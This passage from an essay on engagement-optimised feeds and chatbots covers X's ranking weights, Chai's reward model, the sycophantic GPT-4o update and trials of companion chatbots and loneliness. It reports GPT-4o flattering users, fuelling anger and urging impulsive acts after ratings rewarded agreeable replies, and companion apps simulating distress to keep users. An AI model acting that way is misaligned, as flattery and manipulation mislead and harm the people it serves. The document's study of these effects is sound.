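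In an invented example with two posts by strangers, the model predicts that the student has a 10% chance of liking a clear explanation of a chemistry problem, a 2% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, and that she will look at it for 20 seconds. Those terms come to 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.21. For an insulting post about her university, it predicts a 2% chance of a like, 6% of a reply and 0.05% of a report, and the same 20 seconds of viewing. Those terms come to 0.01 + 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.27. The insult ranks higher on these terms, although she is one-fifth as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it.

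None of the fifteen actions X lists directly measures whether she learned any chemistry, or whether a user had more friends a month later. Some are indirect evidence of learning, since people may copy links to things that helped them, and the sum's negative terms account for posts that users openly dislike.

Rankings of this kind can also conflict with what users say they care about. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, who collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked them about their values. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the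 ranking seemed to learn disproportionately from those replies, a problem that Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes as mistaking outrage for interest.

The study was observational, and a post that conflicts with someone's values may still meet a need. Max-Neef lists dissenting under participation, so an angry reply could be a small way of taking part in public life. But the score counts a reply that persuades a council the same as one that nobody reads.

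Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait. According to 404 Media, he said X had since given the predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* shows only a fourfold increase, since X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other. Bier gave no data for the drop in ragebait. The change still rewards predicted replies, but it plausibly helps because a reply to a friend is more likely to meet the need for affection than a reply to a stranger's provocation.

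X has adjusted these numbers for years. In the code Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted as half a retweet, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. According to Mick's reading of the latest release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the value of a like had risen to 0.708 by late 2026, and X had built labels that remove the reply points from posts that fish for replies. Mick could not confirm that X had turned this removal on.

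X's engineers announced in January 2026 that the feed ranks everything by predicted engagement, as PPC Land reported. In August, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the aim was a system that people like and trust and that feels fair, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. These aims are reasonable, but all three concern how users feel about the feed.

### How companies tune a chatbot

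A company can generate several chatbot replies to the same message and rank them, much as a feed ranks posts. Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, described doing this in an early and unusually frank paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to make chatbots engaging so that users would return. They trained their model, which was small by today's standards, on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

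They first labelled millions of past replies automatically. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. They then trained a separate "reward model" to predict that label from the conversation so far. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed only the one with the highest predicted reward.

Conversations became longer. With 12 million training examples, users sent about 51% more messages per conversation than with the same chatbot and no reward model. (The abstract gives "up to 70%", but this 51% is the largest gain in the paper's results tables.) Irvine and colleagues also tried labelling a reply as good if the user did not press the button asking for a different one. They compared three reward models over 30 days on separate groups of new users, with these changes relative to no reward model:

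| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most also led to the lowest retention. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably real. Even by the company's own standards, then, a long conversation was a poor guide to whether people wanted another one. Length also depended on things that have little to do with people's needs. When the researchers added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter.

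Irvine and colleagues wanted to entertain people, which serves the need for leisure. They neither claimed to make anyone less lonely nor reported measuring loneliness. The test shows that the company could get users to talk more and return more often without finding out whether those who came to Chai for a friend had gained one.

OpenAI goes further and uses such scores to change the model itself. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company starts with a model trained on general text, trains it further on examples of ideal replies, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it.

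These signals are much better than conversation length. Correctness matters for understanding, so a company that rewards it may well help people learn. But a rating of a reply doesn't measure what the person does with it. A correct solution to the student's chemistry problem earns the same reward whether she works through it or pastes it into her homework.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies. OpenAI did not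 publish the weights or separate tests of each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By the Sunday after the release, it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the old version. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block releases over such problems even when the A/B tests look good.

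Thumbs-up ratings measure felt satisfaction rather than engagement, so the episode is instead evidence that asking users whether they like a reply does not fix the problem. The change was also sudden and large enough for people to notice within days. They might never have noticed a model that became a little more agreeable each month. Whether sycophantic replies harm the people who get them is a separate question that requires experiments on users.

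### One user, two selves

Even a company that wanted only to make its users happy could end up giving them false satisfaction. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how with a mathematical model. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

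In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate self decides. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a visit:

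- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user would have gained from doing something else in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call it "span".
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. They call it "moreishness".

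A visit has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W after subtracting what the user gave up. In the second, the deliberate self has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which brings nothing and costs W. Adding up the phases gives:

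length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second result is below zero, the deliberate self never opens the app and both are zero.

The two formulas share the same terms, but *p* lengthens the visit and reduces its value. Every item that moreishness adds costs the user exactly W. An increase in *q* also lengthens the visit, but it makes the visit more valuable as long as *v* is greater than *W*. The following figures are illustrative and come from putting invented numbers into these formulas, with W = 1:

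| Version of the feed | v | q | p | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Posts that hold people's interest for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Posts that are harder to stop scrolling | 3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Posts that take longer to get to the point | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles the value to the user and the other two halve it. A company that measures only length would count them as equally successful. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worth less to the user than the best available content, this is because it is more moreish, spreads less value per item over a longer time, or both. The second fault doesn't require the user to have an impulsive self. A chatbot would have it if it gave the student her answer in eight short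 instalments.

If the company can change only moreishness, it maximizes engagement by raising moreishness until a visit is worth nothing to the user. In the original feed, this happens when *p* reaches about 0.91 and visits average 15 items. Past that point the user quits, so the company sees engagement rise steadily until a heavy user suddenly deletes the app.

But moreish content is often more enjoyable too, and then engagement and value rise together up to a point. If making the original feed as moreish as possible also raised each item's value by up to 1 unit, a visit would be most valuable at about 6 items and have no value at about 20. And if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best possible result. The model therefore gives a reason to find out what kind of content a feed contains, and doesn't support the idea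 that all engagement is bad.

The model relies on the strong assumptions that the values of items are independent draws from a single distribution, that this distribution does not change during a visit, and that people form no habits from one week to the next. In the basic version, interest switches off all at once, but Kleinberg and colleagues find similar behavior when it declines gradually. They give the impulsive self's enjoyment no weight, which seems harsh when someone enjoys a good laugh and only later thinks he should have gone to bed.

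The model's most important assumption for Max-Neef's categories is that the deliberate self can accurately predict what a visit is worth. Such a user may stay too long but is never deceived about the app's value. The model therefore explains time that people regret, whereas a pseudo-satisfier takes up time that people are mistakenly glad they spent. To extend Kleinberg and colleagues' example, suppose the deliberate self believes each item in the original feed is worth 3 when it is really worth 0.5. Each visit then leaves the user 2.5 units worse off overall but seems to leave them 10 better off. The user keeps coming back because, in the model, people stay away from a product only when they know it isn't worth visiting.

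### A real and a false satisfier over 30 days

An even simpler invented example isolates the effect of deception. A person has a need with a gap of 10 units. One product closes 2 units with each use, while another feels just as good but closes none. The person uses whichever product they have once a day until the gap is closed.

The first product closes the gap in five sessions, and the person then stops using it. The person uses the second product once on each of the 30 days, and the gap stays at 10. An engineer who compares the two on sessions per user will choose the second, because it has six times as many. Ratings after each session would not correct the mistake, because by assumption both products feel equally good.

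This result depends heavily on the need staying met, which most needs do not. People who ate well yesterday are hungry today, and the widower who had good company on Tuesday will want some on Wednesday. The example also assumes that nobody ever sees through the false product. Changing those two assumptions gives quite different totals:

| Assumption | Sessions with the real satisfier | Sessions with the false one |
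|---|---|---|
| The gap stays closed | 5 | 30 |
| The gap grows by 1 unit every three days | 14 | 30 |
| The gap grows by 1 unit every day | 30 | 30 |
| The gap stays closed, and users of the false product have a 10% chance of quitting after each session | 5 | 9.6 |
| The same, with a 20% chance of quitting | 5 | 5 |

When the need returns daily, the two products get equal engagement, and the real one would pull ahead if even a few users were disappointed by the false one. When the need stays met, the false product keeps its lead unless about one user in five gives up after each session. The pressure towards false satisfaction is therefore strongest when people stop using a product once it has met their need. By inference, this applies to many questions people ask a chatbot in order to understand something, since a good explanation of how a pension works ends the conversation. It also applies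 to some kinds of participation, such as a dispute with a landlord that the tenants can win.

The need for affection recurs every day, so a chatbot that meets it may not lose users by doing so. But a widower can also get affection from other people. If the chatbot encourages him to call his sister and accept his neighbor's invitations, he will have less time for the chatbot. A company that trains on engagement will then score this help lower than comforting him every evening and changing nothing else. Training on engagement may therefore favor singular satisfiers, which meet one need, over synergic ones, which meet several, even when it does not favor false satisfiers over real ones.

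### Retention and surveys as remedies

Companies know that clicks are a crude measure, and many also track whether people return after weeks or ask them how satisfied they are. Kleinberg and colleagues explain why this can help. If a change makes visits longer but fewer people open the app, the feed has probably become harder to stop using and less valuable. A company that looks only at the people who stayed will miss this change. If satisfaction in surveys rises with the length of a visit and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using. A company can also compare how long people wanted to spend with how long they did.

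Survey answers are much rarer than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to check whether engagement is pointing in the right direction. X seems able to do this. Its code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes no weight for the answers. OpenAI also moved in this direction after the GPT-4o update, saying in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

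These remedies work well against products that people regret using, but much less well against pseudo-satisfiers, whose users are satisfied by definition and may stay for years. Asking the widower in December whether he is still happy with his chatbot would show whether his feeling of satisfaction has lasted. This kind of follow-up would probably have detected the worst of GPT-4o's flattery, but the widower's answer would not show that he is as lonely as ever.

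To measure how a product change affects loneliness, the company could send a short, general loneliness questionnaire to a random sample of users in each arm of an A/B test, several weeks after the test began. Chai put at least 10,000 new users in each group to measure retention, so sample size need not be an obstacle. The sample would need to include people who had quit, since the product may have failed them or they may no longer have needed it.

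## Experiments with companion chatbots

Several groups of researchers have measured people's loneliness before and after they spent time talking to a chatbot. Loneliness fell in some trials, stayed the same in others and rose in the largest. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the researchers often measured different things, and some looked mainly at how people felt straight after a conversation. None of the researchers used Max-Neef's categories, so any classification of their chatbots under them is an inference.

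### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, whose survey showed how many British adults turn to AI for company, also ran the most detailed of these trials. They wanted to vary only how much a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship. They define a "relationship-seeking" chatbot as one that jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had personal experiences, confides in users and shows interest in them.

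Written instructions can make a model behave like this, but users can override them in conversation. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity. They derived the vector from about 16,000 training examples that paired a friendly reply with a distant one, and applied it to the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. Adding the whole vector produced the warmest chatbot in the trial and subtracting it produced the coldest, with three versions in between. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, its warmth moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on instructions.

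The study asked its 2,028 participants to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned which version of the chatbot each person got, whether the person discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They paid participants £12 an hour, so attendance is not evidence that people wanted to talk to the chatbot.

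The trial borrows a distinction from research on addiction between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. They normally rise and fall together, but wanting can persist after liking fades, as when a gambler keeps playing a slot machine he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was "separation distress", based on a weekly question about feeling sad that the conversations were over. Because sadness at an ending isn't quite the same as a desire for more, they also asked how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future.

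| Measure, out of 100 | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding chatbots | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | the gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, no real difference | the gap stayed about the same |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking chatbots |
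| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | asked only at the start and end |

The gap in engagingness closed as people tired of the warm chatbots and slowly came to like the cold ones. People preferred the version with half the steering vector added and found the warmest one off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unsteered model to the preferred version. A company that chooses between models based on first conversations would overestimate how much people will like the warm one a month later.

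The rise in separation distress came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly reflect an ordinary dislike of endings. In a test that didn't rely on questionnaires, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Although saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, 44% did it. Warm chatbots did not get more goodbyes than cold ones on average, because the coldest version got a surprising number.

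To measure lasting satisfaction, the researchers had participants fill in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, then combined the answers into two scores. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (uncertainty range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These estimates are precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit of warmth. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the comparison does not measure whether doing so helped.

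For that, Kirk and colleagues turned to a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the health questions again about a month later. After adjusting for how people started out, those who had discussed their emotions for a month were no better off than people who had talked to the chatbot once (0.01 standard deviations, from −0.04 to 0.07). Those who had debated policy were better off by 0.09. (The paper gives a range of 0.08 to 0.25 for that figure, which is so lopsided that it may be a misprint.)

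This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. They recruited both groups from the same pool and randomly assigned versions of the chatbot within each, but people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may have more free time or steadier lives than those who sign up for a single session. Adjusting for health at the start accounts for initial differences, but not for differences in how participants' health would have changed anyway.

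In the randomized comparison between topics, people who discussed emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations do no direct harm but take the place of something more beneficial. This explanation is plausible but relies on the weaker comparison.

The researchers also classified each participant by whether liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both measures rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependency is forming.

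To show how much of this the warm chatbots caused, they report a "number needed to harm", which epidemiologists use to say how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the rest)

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the odds ratio in the paper, this implies that roughly 25% of people with warm chatbots showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. For emotional conversations with a warm chatbot compared with policy debates with a cold one, the number was 11, or roughly 27% compared with 18%. Most of the people who showed the pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. "Harm" is also a strong word, since the classification depends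 only on whether each person's ratings trended up or down, and it is possible that nobody in this group was harmed.

Emotional conversations with a warm chatbot nevertheless fit the description of a pseudo-satisfier of affection fairly well. People felt better straight after talking to it, felt more understood than people with cold chatbots, and became keener on AI companionship, with no sign of better health to explain it. However, the evidence of demand came mostly from what people said, because the researchers set the schedule. The false sense of satisfaction was also wearing off. Someone who likes the chatbot less every week may eventually see through it or may develop a joyless habit, and four weeks is too short to tell which.

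### Strangers, journals and word games

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with another person, a more realistic alternative for most people than a colder chatbot. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a fellow first-year they didn't know, and others texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

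Loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a stranger, and by about 2% among both those who texted Sam and those who kept the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li had expected Sam to do about as well as the stranger. Sam eased negative mood more than the journal did, so the students felt some satisfaction, but by the end of the fortnight their loneliness had fallen no more than the journal group's.

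The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Sam. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) says it is unclear whether Sam could remember one day's conversation the next. Memory probably matters least, because giving the chatbot a memory made no detectable difference to emotional or social health in Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial. The meeting could matter a good deal, because students who had seen their partner's face and could run into them in the cafeteria might see them as a possible friend.

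Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the commercial companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games are a good control because they also involve typing alone on a phone and offer similar rewards for daily use. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But each group had fewer than 80 people, so by a standard calculation the trial could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. That would be a large effect for ten minutes a day, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

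In Guingrich and Graziano's experiment, the Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect than the word-game players after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. The researchers had asked whether participants wanted support, company or someone to talk to "right now", and they interpret the answers as a desire to connect with other people. If the users acted on that desire, the result would count in Replika's favor, but people whose need for connection Replika had failed to satisfy could give the same answers.

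People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their scores on the social health questionnaire. A pseudo-satisfier would produce this kind of gap between perceived and measured benefit, but so would a questionnaire too general to detect small improvements, such as a slightly better phone call with a parent.

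In both trials, however, most people stopped using the chatbot. Petrova reports that few of the students who had texted Sam continued after the study ended. Guingrich and Graziano found that four weeks after their trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered had kept using it at all, compared with 62% of the word-game players. For most of these participants, the chatbot looks less like a pseudo-satisfier than a product that cheered them up a little and then bored them. But most of them had not sought out an AI companion. People who download Replika when they feel low and still use it a year later could respond quite differently, and a trial that recruits the general public will include few of them.

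### Trials in which loneliness fell

The best-known evidence in favor of companion chatbots comes from the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which varied the chatbot's instructions. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a deliberately useless version had no effect on loneliness, a helpful version without empathy reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. A single 15-minute conversation with the empathetic version reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. It also helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, according to De Freitas's later summary, and the main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

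The comparison with the useless chatbot shows that the benefit did not come merely from having something to type into, and the comparison with YouTube makes distraction an unlikely explanation. De Freitas and colleagues then had people talk to the companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. People felt relief each day, but it did not build up from one session to the next, and De Freitas now describes it as acute rather than durable.

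How much this matters depends on what one expects of a satisfier. The need for affection returns every day, so a conversation that makes a widower less lonely for the rest of the night does him real good, even if he is just as lonely the next day. By that reasoning, the experiments support calling the chatbot a small singular satisfier of affection. But the reasoning holds only if the relief lasts. If it fades ten minutes after he puts down the phone, the experiments have measured only felt satisfaction, which a pseudo-satisfier would also produce.

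De Freitas also cites a six-week trial he co-authored that comes closer to measuring lasting satisfaction. College students who received a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. If that result holds up, the app was arguably synergic, since students who feel part of a university may also find it easier to take part in university life. The trial's weakness is that the control group received nothing. Students who receive a new app from researchers may expect to feel better and answer accordingly, and a daily journal might have provided some of the same benefits.

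*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks and half went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard 27-point scale fell by about 6 points with Therabot and by fewer than 3 on the waiting list, and the difference remained four weeks later.

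This effect is far larger than any in the companion trials, and because it outlasted the treatment period, it can't be mere felt satisfaction. Comparison with a waiting list exaggerates a treatment's effect, because people on the list know they are getting nothing and may put off seeking other help. Even so, it would be unreasonable to call Therabot a pseudo-satisfier. But treating depression mainly serves the need for protection. Therabot might also help meet a patient's need for affection indirectly, by making it easier to get out of bed and see people, but the trial was not designed to test this. Kirk and colleagues say their conclusions concern general-purpose AI used for emotional support, not AI trained for therapy.

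In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also report a fall in loneliness, though they are careful not to attribute it to the chatbot. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Across all nine combinations, people became very slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, both changes could have had another cause, such as a change of season.

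The differences between the nine groups were tiny, but they are better evidence because people were assigned to the groups at random. At the same level of use, people who talked by voice ended up less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The chatbot expressed more empathy in typed conversations than in spoken ones, so here too, more sympathetic words did not go with less loneliness.

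Fang and colleagues are more often cited for finding that people who used ChatGPT longest each day became lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these changes. Adjusting for loneliness at the start only partly solves this problem. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, whatever it said.

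### When the chatbot takes the place of people

The largest trial so far had the worst result for chatbots. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those asked to talk to an AI rated the conversations as enjoyable, but they became lonelier, more depressed in mood and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

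These participants used ordinary products, and the researchers compared them with people living their normal lives. Pleasant conversations that leave people lonelier and with less company are close to the kind of pseudo-satisfier that makes a need harder to meet later. The harm may have been very small, though. With about 6,000 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which no individual would notice. The participants also talked to the AI because researchers had asked them to, so some may have had to log a conversation when they would rather have rung a friend. Few people would choose to use a chatbot that way.

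Two other trials also found slightly worse results for personal topics. Kirk and colleagues found this for emotional health, and Fang and colleagues found that personal topics left people a little lonelier than open-ended ones. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking with an AI may sometimes prolong rumination and make someone less inclined to go out. The assignment itself could also contribute, since a person with no particular troubles may well feel worse if they have to find one to discuss every weekday.

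Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested displacement by taking AI away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for two weeks, or for one day in the control group. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and monitored lapses. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group. Participants also had more in-person contact with others and felt better supported, and they worked about as long as before. Two weeks after the restriction ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

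Hardly any of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. ChatGPT seems to have replaced small occasions for contact. Some described asking relatives for recipes, or thinking through ideas with colleagues, when they would otherwise have asked the chatbot. This suggests that everyday use of an assistant is a mild inhibiting satisfier, because it serves understanding, or at least gets the work done, but takes a little away from affection as a side effect.

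This result calls for caution too, because participants knew which group they were in, and about 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of those who gave up AI for the full two weeks. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but the adjustment only works if the dropouts resembled the people who stayed in the ways that matter. General wellbeing and emotional state also did not improve. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, while hours of daily use made no difference. That fits the idea that the benefit depends on whether asking the chatbot has become a habit.

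### Why the results differ

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | adults; 15 minutes, or daily for a week | YouTube, a journal, a person | less lonely after a session, with no build-up |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students, 2 weeks | a journal, a stranger | no better than the journal, worse than the stranger |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | word games | no detectable difference |
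| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | colder versions of the chatbot | no difference in health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | other ways of using ChatGPT | tiny differences |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 adults, 4 weeks | usual behavior | lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | less lonely without AI |
| Six-week wellness app | college students | no app | less lonely |
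| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults with symptoms or at risk, 4 weeks | a waiting list | fewer symptoms |

The most famous disagreement comes from when each study measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues measured it around each conversation, while Li and colleagues measured it before and after a two-week period. The students who texted Sam also felt better in the short term, so the two teams largely agree about the immediate effect, and De Freitas agrees with Li that these improvements don't accumulate. Timing also explains the comparison with people. A chatbot can match a stranger for 15 minutes, but over two weeks two strangers can get to know each other, and a third of Li's pairs exchanged contact details to stay in touch. Longer observation hasn't shown a benefit from chatbots so far. A year-long survey by members of the same laboratory linked more chatbot use to slightly more loneliness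 later on, and more loneliness to more chatbot use later on.

The choice of control explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. Outperforming no intervention is easier than outperforming journaling, and the wellness app and Therabot were compared only with no intervention. But the chatbots in the French trial did worse than the control group, which also received no intervention.

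Differences between the products explain that contrast better. Therabot's designers built it to change how patients think and behave between sessions, and the wellness app's designers had similar aims. The French participants mostly had a general-purpose tool and an instruction to talk about themselves. If this explanation is right, a chatbot does lasting good when it gets users to do something after they close it. The trials don't test this directly, because nobody has randomly assigned people to either a companion that encourages them to leave the house or an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

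The participants also differed, since patients with depression have a lot of room for improvement, whereas most of Li's students weren't very lonely to begin with and had a campus full of other first-years. Dunn told UBC Psychology that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is encouraging, although loneliness can fall for many reasons. None of the randomized trials in the table recruited people because they were isolated. There is therefore fairly good evidence that companion chatbots do nothing lasting for affection in people like the student, but very little evidence either way for people like the widower.

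### The chance to give care

Li thinks Sam failed because a chatbot gives its users a lot but "you never have the chance to give something back." She believes that giving support as well as receiving it makes people feel that they matter, which fits Max-Neef's view of affection.

Several details of the experiment fit this explanation. Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human partners, so if receiving care were enough, Sam should have been more effective. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. After the study, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by the chatbot users and then the journal writers. Presumably people find a chatbot easier to drop than a classmate, because the classmate might mind.

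But the researchers varied whether the partner was human, not how much care the partner gave, and human partners differ from chatbots in many other ways. A fellow student can suggest lunch or bring someone along to a study group. They have also chosen to reply when they could have been doing something else, which may matter more than any amount of sympathy from software that always replies. Any of these differences could explain both the fall in loneliness and the wish to keep texting. The hypothesis is good, but so far it is an interpretation of a single trial.

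The need to give care could also take two forms, with very different consequences. If people need only the feeling of giving care, a company can supply it by making a chatbot seem needy. De Freitas argues that companion apps already draw on people's urge to look after others when they simulate distress, for instance to stop users from leaving, and he worries that care may go to the app instead of to other people. He thinks elderly people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable because they have fewer outlets for their care. If care has to do somebody some good, as one side of the dispute about reciprocity would hold, a needy chatbot would be an unusually pure pseudo-satisfier, because it would give users the feeling of looking after someone when there was nobody to look after.

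Existing trials provide only weak evidence about which version is right. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots expressed emotions and confided in their users, which gave people something to respond to kindly, but this did not measurably improve users' social health. Fang and colleagues, however, found that participants who empathized with ChatGPT's apparent emotions ended up somewhat less lonely. This correlation may exist simply because warm-hearted people have more friends.

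Researchers could test Li's hypothesis directly at little expense. They could pair up strangers and ask one of each pair only to give support and the other only to receive it, then have other participants talk with either a chatbot that sometimes asks for help or one that never does. If the human givers became less lonely than the human receivers, that would support the hypothesis, which has not yet had a real test. If people who helped the chatbot gained nothing, the benefit of giving support would seem to depend on there being someone to help.

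## Experiments that take social media away

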